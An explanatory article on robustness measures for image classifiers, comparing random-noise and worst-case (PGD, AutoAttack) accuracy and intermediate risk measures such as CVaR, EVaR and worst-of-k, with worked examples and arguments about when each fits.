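# Robustness measures between random noise and worst-case perturbation

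## Two ways to test a model on disturbed inputs

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not change the answer. For example, a little grain from a camera sensor should not change how a model classifies a photograph of a ship. Researchers have studied robustness mostly in image classifiers. They either disturb each test image at random or search for the disturbance that does the most damage, and then count the model's errors. The two tests often give very different scores for the same model, and since about 2019 a number of researchers have proposed measures that lie between them.

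### One image and everything near it

A classifier is a function, h, that takes an input x and returns a label. The usual small test dataset is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes such as ship, frog or truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers. It computes a score for each class from these numbers, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable class.

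Suppose the photograph shows a ship. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the model did on it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to "ship". This loss is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many labelled photographs. Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test photographs that the trained model labels correctly.

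A perturbation set, Δ, contains all the changes δ to an input that a test allows. For CIFAR-10, the customary set lets each of the 3,072 numbers in an image move up or down by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This set is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 and called an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. A person would hardly notice such a change to the ship, yet the set contains 17^3,072 whole-number changes, because each of the 3,072 entries can change by any of 17 values. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose the ball as a stand-in for images that look alike to people and wanted better notions of visual similarity to follow. The tester decides which set to use, and can also define one by rotations, blurs or changes of lighting.

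A perturbation distribution, r, specifies how likely each change in the set is. With the uniform distribution over the ball, each of the 3,072 numbers changes by an independent random amount between −8/255 and +8/255, which adds faint coloured static to the image of the ship. A Gaussian distribution makes small changes more common than large ones.

With these pieces, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the two kinds of test as two averages of the loss. In slightly simplified notation:

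average-case loss = E over (x, y) of [ E over δ ∼ r of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

adversarial loss = E over (x, y) of [ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and E is an expected value, the average over many draws. Both lines average over images, but for each image the first averages the loss over perturbations and the second takes the maximum loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, subtracting each result from 1 gives an accuracy. The first line gives average-case accuracy, the share of correct answers when perturbations are drawn at random from r. The second gives adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly under every perturbation in Δ. If the model mislabels just one of the ship's 17^3,072 versions, the ship counts as wrong in adversarial accuracy, but average-case accuracy barely changes.

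The average is also easier to measure than the maximum. Random sampling estimates the average well. Robey and colleagues drew 100 perturbations for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so their score rests on a million predictions. But no amount of sampling can establish the maximum over so large a set of perturbations. In practice, "adversarial accuracy" therefore means the share of images the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the tester has tried, and a weak attack can overstate it.

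### Searching for the worst perturbation

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network already requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which to turn each weight so that the loss falls. The same calculation, done with respect to the pixels, gives the direction in which to move each colour value so that the loss rises. PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation set around the ship, computes this gradient, moves every colour value by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

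x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(h(x′), y)) )

The symbol α is the step size, the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the image x′, and Π is the projection back within the limit. The attack is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 during training, with perturbations limited to 8, and 20 such steps in their hardest test. To check whether PGD was missing much worse points, they restarted it from 100,000 random positions around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated, far more damaging perturbations might exist.

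That confidence turned out to be somewhat too high, because a model can appear robust simply because the attack failed to find an adversarial example that exists. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two causes in particular: the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result, and the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published defence, this happened for almost every pixel. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's answers, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

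Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, which halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients in a different way, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one, AutoAttack or a version that takes slightly more computation found a lower adversarial accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was larger than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still names it as the standard tool of RobustBench,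 the field's reference leaderboard.

Even so, a score under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. RobustBench lists a 2024 model, MeanSparse, that classified 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack but 73.10% once somebody adapted the attack to its design. For another entry, the figure fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but so far mostly for networks with low accuracy. One small network on the same leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, has a proven adversarial accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true adversarial accuracy lies between the two.

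### Training on perturbed images

Both kinds of test have a matching way to train. Adversarial training runs PGD on each photograph in a training batch against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. The attack starts over with the next batch because the weights have changed. Mądry and colleagues describe this as choosing weights to minimize the adversarial loss above, which is a maximum over perturbations. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps, while ordinary training of such a network gave 95.2% on clean images. Later models have improved on both figures without closing the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found mean accuracies of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points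 below that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

Corruption training replaces the attack in adversarial training with random noise. Each time a photograph comes up, the procedure adds one sample of noise from the perturbation distribution and trains on the result. Robey and colleagues trace the idea to work by Holmstrom and Koistinen in 1992. Corruption training adds almost no training time. In *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a pass through the training data for one CIFAR-10 network took 3 seconds with corruption training, the same as with ordinary training, and 30 seconds with PGD adversarial training.

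### Corruptions and natural shifts

Two other families of tests cover more of what can happen to a photograph than pixel noise inside a small ball. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption, including motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The corruptions are applied to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The benchmark is an average-case test with a broader set of perturbations, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions it contains. Its summary score weights all 15 kinds equally, regardless of how often each occurs where a particular camera is used.

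The other family uses unmodified images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses the term natural distribution shift for a difference between training and test data that involves only such images. Its examples include ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes. Nobody can write down Δ or r for such a shift, because the differences in scene, lighting and object type have no exact description.

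### The gap between the two scores

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 without perturbed images and scored it three times. The second and third scores use the same perturbation set, the ball of radius 8/255.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed images | 94.38% |
| Uniform random noise, 100 draws per image | 91.31% |
| PGD | 1.25% |

Random noise lowers the network's accuracy by about three points, while an attack under exactly the same limits on changes to the image lowers it by 93. These are historical figures for a small network on a small dataset, so they shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

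Other experiments found the same gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same architecture and a radius of 0.03, which is nearly 8/255, and obtained 94.85% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Under uniform noise, their network was correct for 97.64% of perturbations. This exceeds the 91.31% above mainly because they excluded images the network misclassified without noise; counting those as failures lowers the figure to roughly 92.6%. The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench, which has a different architecture, falls from 94.78% on clean images to 0.0% under attack.

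A network's average-case score depends a lot on the choice of distribution. When Zhang and colleagues raised the radius to 0.1, their ordinary network's accuracy on noisy images fell to 61.65% with uniform noise and 44.2% with Gaussian noise. So "accuracy under random noise" has no definite value until the noise is specified, and experimenters have usually picked uniform or Gaussian noise because it is easy to generate. The 8/255 limit in the adversarial test is also a convention. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, summarize the usual complaints about the two scores: the worst case puts too much weight on a single point, and the average case is "not robust enough". They suspect that people want a measure between the two.

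Suppose someone is about to deploy the network from the table and wants to know how many of the next thousand photographs it will get wrong. If the scores are treated as forecasts, the one under random noise gives about 87 errors and the one under PGD about 988. The camera will add some noise of its own. The photographs may also be taken in fog or show ships unlike those in the training data, and an attacker may alter them before they reach the network. Which score, if either, can be used to estimate how often the model will fail in use?

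## Definitions that lie between the average and the worst case

For a single image, the losses under all permitted perturbations form a distribution. Average-case loss is the mean of that distribution, and adversarial loss is its largest value. The measures in between summarize the same distribution in other ways, and most have a parameter that moves the result closer to the mean or to the largest value. A tester computes the measure for each image and then averages over images.

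To compare the formulas below, suppose the perturbation set consists of 1,000 equally likely perturbations of the ship photograph. On 900 of them the loss is 0.1, so the network gives "ship" a probability of about 0.90. On 90 the loss is 1 and the probability is 0.37, but "ship" is still the most probable class. On the remaining 10 the loss is 5, the probability of "ship" is below 0.01, and the network misclassifies the image. The mean loss is 0.23 and the maximum is 5. In the formulas, L is the loss on a random perturbation of one fixed image, and P and E are probabilities and expected values over the perturbation distribution r.

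### Failure probabilities and quantiles

The simplest measure counts errors and disregards the size of the loss. The local failure probability of an image is

p(x) = P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ], with δ ∼ r

and its probabilistic robustness is 1 − p(x). For the ship, p(x) = 0.01. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, extended such per-input probabilities to a risk for a whole network, and Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the network-level quantity as an average over inputs. If the label decides what counts as correct, the average of 1 − p(x) is just average-case accuracy under another name. The new information lies in how p(x) differs from one image to the next.

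Robey and colleagues use that information by setting a cut-off. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an image as robust if at most a share ρ of its perturbations cause an error. Quantile accuracy is then

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs with p(x) ≤ ρ

The ship passes at ρ = 0.05 and fails at ρ = 0.005. At ρ = 0, an image passes only if its errors have probability zero. At ρ = 1, every image passes, so the score is trivially 100% rather than the average-case accuracy.

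The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network from the previous section has a quantile accuracy of 86.35% at ρ = 0.1, 84.20% at ρ = 0.05 and 79.17% at ρ = 0.01. Its accuracy under PGD is 1.25%, so for at least 77.9% of the test images (79.17% − 1.25%), the attack finds an error inside the ball even though at most 1% of random perturbations cause one.

The same cut-off works for losses of any size. Robey and colleagues define the ρ-essential supremum as

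u(ρ) = the smallest u for which P[ L > u ] ≤ ρ

In finance this quantile is called value at risk. For the ship at ρ = 0.05 it equals 1, because 10% of the perturbations have a loss above 0.1, which exceeds the allowed 5%, and only 1% have a loss above 1. At ρ = 0 it becomes the essential supremum, explained below. No value of ρ reliably gives the mean. Robey and colleagues point to ρ = 1/2 when the noise is symmetric, but the losses would have to be symmetric too. For the ship, ρ = 1/2 gives the median loss of 0.1, while the mean is 0.23. For ρ = 1, Robey and colleagues set the objective equal to the average-case loss.

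A quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If the ten errors had a loss of 500 instead of 5, u(0.05) would still be 1. The quantile of a combined loss can also exceed the sum of the separate quantiles, a standard objection in finance that *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) repeats. Suppose a system contains two classifiers, each of which errs on its own separate 4% of perturbations. With a loss of 1 per error, each classifier has a 95% quantile of 0, but their combined loss is 1 on 8% of perturbations, so its 95% quantile is 1.

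### Averages over the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) removes both problems by taking the mean loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. For the ship at ρ = 0.05, this tail consists of 50 perturbations, the 10 errors and 40 of those with loss 1, so CVaR is (10 × 5 + 40 × 1)/50 = 1.8. At ρ = 1 the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR is the mean. As ρ goes to 0, CVaR rises to the essential supremum.

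An equivalent formula avoids having to identify the tail first:

CVaR(ρ) = min over α of { α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ }

Here α is a trial threshold, and the formula adds to it 1/ρ times the average excess over α. Setting α = u(ρ), the quantile, always minimizes the result. With α = 1, only the errors exceed the threshold, each by 4, and the result is 1 + (0.01 × 4)/0.05 = 1.8. The formula is convex in α for any network, which is why training methods use it.

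Many papers also describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the quantile. Robey and colleagues require the distribution to be continuous for this description. Without this condition, the description can be wrong. In the example, 90 perturbations tie at the quantile, and the conditional average includes all of them. It therefore covers the worst 10% instead of the worst 5%, and equals 1.4. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, write CVaR as an average of quantiles, which in the present notation is (1/ρ) times the integral of u(s) from s = 0 to ρ. This form handles ties correctly and again gives 1.8.

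Throughout, ρ is the share of perturbations in the tail, so a smaller ρ is stricter. Robey and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in *PRBench*, label CVaR by 1 − ρ, so their "CVaR at 0.95" is the average over the worst 5%. Other authors label it by ρ itself. Comparing CVaR numbers across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

### Powers, exponentials and repeated draws

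Instead of cutting off a tail, one can keep every perturbation and give high losses more weight. The intermediate-q loss of Rice and colleagues is the q-norm of the loss:

‖L‖_q = ( E[ L^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the mean. As q increases, the large losses dominate. The ten errors contribute 22% of the sum at q = 1, 72% at q = 2 and nearly all of it at q = 10. The measure is 0.23, 0.59 and 3.2 at these values of q, and it approaches 5 as q goes to infinity. Rice and colleagues give Gaussian noise as a case where intermediate values of q are useful. A Gaussian does not limit perturbation size, so the worst case may be a wildly altered image that never occurs, while typical Gaussian samples are rarely good adversarial examples.

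The tilted loss, which Robey and colleagues credit to work by Li and colleagues from 2020 and 2021, replaces the power by an exponential:

tilted loss(t) = (1/t) · ln E[ e^(tL) ]

For small t, e^(tL) is close to 1 + tL, and the formula reduces to the mean. For large t, the largest loss dominates the result. The ship scores 1.0 at t = 1 and 4.5 at t = 10. Insurers have long used the same expression to set premiums, with t as their degree of risk aversion. The effect of a given t depends on the units of the loss, since doubling every loss is equivalent to doubling t and then doubling the result. A t that suits cross-entropy may therefore be far too large or too small for another loss.

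Robey and colleagues object that neither q nor t has a clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model, which makes both hard to choose. Entropic value at risk ties t to a tail share. It starts from Chernoff's inequality, by which the probability that L reaches u is at most E[e^(tL)]/e^(tu) for any positive t. Setting this bound equal to ρ and solving for u gives a threshold that the loss reaches with probability at most ρ. Each t gives a different threshold, and entropic value at risk is the lowest of them:

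EVaR(ρ) = min over t > 0 of { tilted loss(t) + ln(1/ρ)/t }

At ρ = 1 it equals the mean and as ρ goes to 0 it tends to the essential supremum. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that it is never below CVaR at the same level. For the ship at ρ = 0.05 the best t is about 1.2 and EVaR is 3.9, more than twice the CVaR. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *PRASS*, applied it to input perturbations on the ground that it draws on the entire distribution of losses and not just the tail. (Their definition of EVaR labels it by the tail share, and their theorem about its limits labels it by one minus the tail share.)

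The last measure needs no weighting at all. Draw k perturbations independently from r and keep the highest loss:

worst-of-k = E[ max(L₁, …, L_k) ]

With k = 1, the expected worst loss is the mean, and it approaches the essential supremum as k grows. Ten draws all miss the ship's errors with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the expected worst loss is 1.1. With 100 draws, that probability falls to 37% and the expected worst loss rises to 3.5.

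| Measure | Setting | Value for the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | | 0.23 |
| Quantile, u(ρ) | ρ = 0.05 | 1 |
| CVaR | ρ = 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Entropic value at risk | ρ = 0.05 | 3.9 |
| Intermediate-q loss | q = 2 | 0.59 |
| Intermediate-q loss | q = 10 | 3.2 |
| Tilted loss | t = 1 | 1.0 |
| Tilted loss | t = 10 | 4.5 |
| Worst-of-k | k = 10 | 1.1 |
| Worst-of-k | k = 100 | 3.5 |
| Maximum loss | | 5 |

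The results for one network and one photograph thus range from 0.23 to 5. An intermediate score means little without its parameter, and even two measures with the same ρ can differ by a factor of four.

### Why the upper limit is not quite the maximum

The essential supremum is the smallest u for which P[L > u] = 0. All the formulas above depend on the loss only through probabilities, so changing the loss on a set of perturbations with probability zero changes none of them, however large the new loss is. Under continuous noise, every single perturbation has probability zero, so an isolated error affects none of these measures, though it does affect adversarial loss, which is a true maximum.

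*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos et al., 2023) gives an example with two data points in the plane, one from each class. A classifier splits the plane halfway between them and classifies every location correctly except one of the data points. Random noise almost surely moves that point to a location the classifier gets right. The essential supremum of the loss is therefore 0 for both points, even though the classifier gets one of them wrong without noise.

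Such a classifier is artificial. If the loss varies continuously with the input, perturbations close to a high-loss perturbation have nearly the same loss. If the noise can also reach every part of the perturbation set, these nearby perturbations together have positive probability, so the essential supremum equals the maximum. Rice and colleagues therefore state their result for smooth losses and exclude right-or-wrong scoring.

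On a computer, the essential supremum equals the maximum for a different reason. If the ship's 17^3,072 whole-number versions are all equally likely, each has a probability of about 10^−3,780, which is more than zero. But if only one version caused an error, worst-of-k would need on the order of 10^3,780 draws to find it. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the intermediate-q loss would not reach 0.5 until q was about 12,600, and these values of k and q are both far larger than any practical setting.

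Bungert and colleagues also point out that quantile accuracy, at any tolerance, counts an image as robust if the network classifies most of its perturbed versions correctly, even when it misclassifies the image itself. To fix this, they take, for each image, the larger of the loss on the original image and the loss that the tolerance allows for. Zhao's definition has the opposite weakness because it compares the network's answer on a perturbed image with its answer on the original, not with the label. A network that consistently calls the ship a truck therefore counts as perfectly robust. Testers who discard misclassified images beforehand avoid both problems, but their scores then describe only the images that the network already classifies correctly.

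### When an answer is simply right or wrong

The measures are much easier to compare if the loss L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Every measure is then a function of p(x), the probability that L equals 1. Bungert and colleagues set up their theory this way, applying a general function Ψ to p(x) and averaging the result over inputs.

The functions follow from the definitions. The quantile loss is 1 if p exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise, written 1[p > ρ]. For CVaR, if p is smaller than ρ, all the errors fit into the tail and make up a share p/ρ of it; otherwise the tail consists entirely of errors. CVaR is therefore min(p/ρ, 1), which Bungert and colleagues identify as the smallest concave function lying above the quantile's step. Since 1^q = 1, the expected value of L^q is p, so the intermediate-q loss is p^(1/q). The tilted loss is (1/t) · ln(1 − p + p·e^t). All k independent draws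 are correct with probability (1 − p)^k, so worst-of-k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two networks can both err on 1% of all perturbed images but distribute those errors differently. The "even" network has p(x) = 0.01 on every image. The "patchy" network is always wrong on 1% of images, where p(x) = 1, and never wrong on the rest, where p(x) = 0.

| Measure, averaged over images | Function of p | Even network | Patchy network |
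|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | p | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 1[p > ρ] | 0 | 0.01 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.005 | 1[p > ρ] | 1 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | min(p/ρ, 1) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| EVaR, ρ = 0.05 | min over t of (1/t) · ln((1 − p + p·e^t)/ρ) | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Intermediate-q, q = 10 | p^(1/q) | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | (1/t) · ln(1 − p + p·e^t) | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Worst-of-k, k = 100 | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.63 | 0.01 |
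| Essential supremum | 1[p > 0] | 1 | 0.01 |

The patchy network scores 0.01 in every row because each image either always fails or never fails, and every function maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. The even network scores worse on everything except the average and the looser quantile. Apart from the quantile, the intermediate functions are all concave, so Jensen's inequality implies that, at a fixed average failure rate, the score is highest when every image has the same p(x) and lowest when each image either always fails or never fails. The difference between such a score and the average therefore reflects how widely the failures are spread over images.

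Quantile accuracy uses a step function, so the result depends on the tolerance ρ at which the step is placed. At ρ = 0.05, the even network has a quantile accuracy of 100% and the patchy network has 99%. At ρ = 0.005, the even network drops to 0% while the patchy network stays at 99%. A paper that reports only one tolerance could therefore rank either network higher.

If the noise in use matched r, each network would make about 10 errors in 1,000 photographs. The average is the only row that gives this figure. The other rows matter when the same scene is photographed again. If the camera took a second picture of each ship, with fresh noise, the even network would get both pictures wrong for one ship in 10,000, and the patchy network for one in 100.

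### CVaR as a worst case over noise distributions

So far r has been fixed. CVaR can also be read as a statement about what happens if r is somewhat wrong. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, build a training method on the identity

CVaR(ρ) = max over Q of E_Q[ L ]

where Q ranges over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/ρ times as likely as it is under the original distribution, here r. In the ship example each perturbation has probability 0.001, and at ρ = 0.05 somebody who wants to raise the average loss may increase any of these to at most 0.02. The best they can do is to put 0.02 on each of the 50 worst perturbations and nothing on the others. The mean loss is then 0.02 × (10 × 5 + 40 × 1) = 1.8, the CVaR. The ten errors now carry 20% of the probability instead of 1%.

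Entropic value at risk (EVaR) has the same structure with a different limit on Q. It limits the relative entropy of Q with respect to r, an overall measure of how far the two distributions differ, to at most ln(1/ρ), instead of capping each outcome. This allows Q to concentrate more on a few outcomes. In the example, Q can put about 76% of the probability on the ten errors, which is why EVaR is so much higher. Worst-of-k also fits this structure, because the highest of k draws follows a reweighted version of the original distribution in which no outcome is more than k times as likely as before. Worst-of-k can therefore never exceed CVaR at ρ = 1/k. For the ship, the worst of 20 draws has an expected loss of 1.6, just under the CVaR of 1.8 at ρ = 0.05.

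CVaR at 5% therefore covers some modest mistakes about the noise, but not all. If the real camera produced only the half of all perturbations that brighten the image overall, each would be twice as likely as under r, well within the limit of 20. In 3,072 dimensions, though, tiny changes can break the limit. Suppose the real noise is uniform with radius 7.99/255 instead of 8/255. The smaller ball has less volume, so the density is higher by a factor of (8/7.99)^3,072, which is about 47. The CVaR at 5% then gives no guarantee about the average loss under this noise, even though nobody could tell the two kinds of noise apart by eye.

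Some researchers therefore search for bad distributions instead of reweighting a given one. In *PRASS*, Zhang and colleagues adjust the parameters of the noise distribution to raise the loss. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) describes a method that trains a small network to produce a conservative perturbation distribution for a fixed classifier, then estimates the failure rate by sampling from it. The result then depends on which distributions the search can reach.

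### Tails over inputs and smaller perturbation sets

The same formulas can describe entirely different tails. Curi and colleagues take the tail over data points, so their CVaR is the average loss on the hardest share of examples, without any perturbation of the input. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) focuses on the worst class. In that paper, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average adversarial accuracy of 51%, but only about 23% on its weakest class. Both figures already evaluate each image under its worst perturbation, and the second also selects the worst class.

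"CVaR at 5%" can legitimately refer to three different quantities, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. Taking the worst 5% of perturbations of each image and averaging over images gives 0.20 for the even network and 0.01 for the patchy one, as in the table. Taking the worst 5% of images by failure probability gives 0.01 for the even network and 0.20 for the patchy one. Pooling all perturbed images and taking the worst 5% of the pool gives 0.20 for both.

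*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, defines a recent measure that belongs with the tails over inputs, although its name suggests a place on the same scale. Each correctly classified image has a critical radius, the largest radius at which no perturbation changes the network's answer. The robustness margin is a low quantile of these radii across images. With a permitted error of 5%, it is the radius at which 95% of the images still have no adversarial example. Ordinary adversarial accuracy instead gives the share of images that survive at a fixed radius. The permitted error applies only across images, so a single adversarial perturbation is still enough for an image to fail, as in the worst-case test.

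Another compromise is to measure adversarial accuracy at a smaller radius, which doesn't require choosing a distribution. Adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy at radius 0 and falls as the radius grows. A smaller radius excludes large perturbations even if they are common, whereas a tolerance ρ excludes rare ones even if they are small. For a linear classifier and a Euclidean ball, the two approaches are equivalent because the failure probability depends only on the distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network and CIFAR-10's customary ball, they are almost unrelated. Perturbations within half the radius make up 2^−3,072 of the ball's volume, about 10^−925, so uniform noise effectively never produces one. A network could therefore have 100% adversarial accuracy at radius 4/255 and still fail on most random perturbations at 8/255. It could also have an adversarial example at 4/255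 for every image and a quantile accuracy of 100% at 8/255.

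## The arguments for each measure: who or what chooses the perturbation

A tester should choose which measure to report based largely on where the perturbations come from once the system is in use. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, whereas nobody selects rain or sensor noise for that purpose. Some cases fall in between, such as a user who keeps resubmitting a picture until a filter lets it through.

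### When somebody searches for errors

People will attack a system as long as they gain from its mistakes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) starts from this premise, and its examples include getting spam, malware and indecent images past a filter. Such an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, however rare, and can use the gradient to search for it. Optimisation also helps to find weaknesses when the perturbations look like weather. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), light snow adjusted by an optimiser exposed weaknesses in classifiers more effectively than heavy snow falling at random.

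An attacker who has no access to gradients can still often succeed by guessing. Suppose an image has a local failure probability of 0.001 and the attacker submits 1,000 copies, each with fresh random noise. The model classifies all of them correctly with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds 63% of the time. The success rate rises to 99% with 4,600 copies, but is only 1% if the site blocks the account after ten attempts. This success rate is the worst-of-k measure with an error counted as 1, so worst-of-k describes an attacker who can guess but cannot follow a gradient.

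The 63% figure holds only if the image the attacker has to use has a failure probability of 0.001. If 0.001 is instead an average over images, and the network always fails on some and never on the rest, then retrying the same image doesn't help. An attacker who can switch images still has a 63% chance.

The other argument for the worst case is that it requires no assumption about the noise distribution. A model that classifies an image correctly under every perturbation in Δ also does so under any noise confined to Δ. Random testing cannot establish this. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. They conclude that a powerful attacker's failure is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause errors either.

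If the attack succeeds, however, the tester learns only that an error exists, not how often noise would produce it. Since attacks still succeed on many images, the guarantee about noise is weak. The small CIFAR-10 network has a proven adversarial accuracy of 32.24%, so the proof does not rule out that it misclassifies 67.76% of noisy images.

The guarantee also covers only perturbations in the chosen set. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes, because otherwise no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. They concede that the usual norm balls do not match real threats, but argue that a model that fails inside one will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

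### When nobody does

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product that an attacker would have to attack with changes too small for people to see, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because the viewers won't mind. To make self-driving cars miss a stop sign, an attacker can knock it over. Wind also knocks over stop signs, so the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

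In their simplest attack, the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images and hopes for an error. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it raises the error rate on clean images.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit model, which nobody had broken within its ball. When they altered only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, the digits stayed legible but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Lines drawn across the image at random angles fooled the model after a median of six tries. These results support better perturbation sets more than they support averages, because a worst-case test could include cropping, lines and altered backgrounds.

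*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* contains a more direct argument for the average. Suppose one network for diagnosing disease from scans withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise from the equipment often causes errors on the other 20%. Another network is correct on 95% of random perturbations overall but withstands every perturbation on far fewer scans. If "often" means half the time, the first network gets 10% of noisy scans wrong and the second gets 5% wrong. A hospital with no attackers to worry about should prefer the second network, despite its lower adversarial accuracy.

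Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, dissented in a section of his own. He argued that the volume of the error region is mostly irrelevant to security. A single step along the sign of the gradient leads to one point, which has no volume, yet for most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. The attacker can also repeat the attack and may be able to reuse it on other models. Goodfellow wanted testers to approximate the real mixture of situations with and without an attacker, because he thought it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

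If a share a of inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × adversarial accuracy

In a chart in the paper, an undefended model and an adversarially trained one break even at a = 7.1%. Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 models give a higher figure. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.59 points and raises accuracy under attack from about zero to 53.44%, so it improves the weighted sum only if a exceeds 7.59/(7.59 + 53.44), or 12.4%. Both figures are correct only if all errors are equally harmful. If one piece of malware that gets through does more harm than a hundred false alarms, the break-even share is much lower. The weighted sum is also a simpler compromise between the extremes than a quantile or a tail average.

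### Accepting some failures

Rice and colleagues object that the worst case puts too much weight on a single point, but they also warn that the average can hide small regions of high loss that random noise sometimes reaches. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events. They point to control theory and operations research, where engineers have long required constraints to hold with high probability instead of always.

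Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue from how people already treat risk. They observe that without an attacker, inputs come from some real-world distribution, so failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. Their criterion requires that when two random inputs lie close together, the outputs are, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most k times as far apart as the inputs.

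Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly have some adversarial example, so testing whether one exists does not help the manufacturer decide whether the vehicle is safe to sell. The manufacturer can instead compare the probability of failure with an accepted limit. Zhao connects such limits to existing safety principles such as ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". He treats adversarial robustness as a security matter and failure probabilities as a safety matter.

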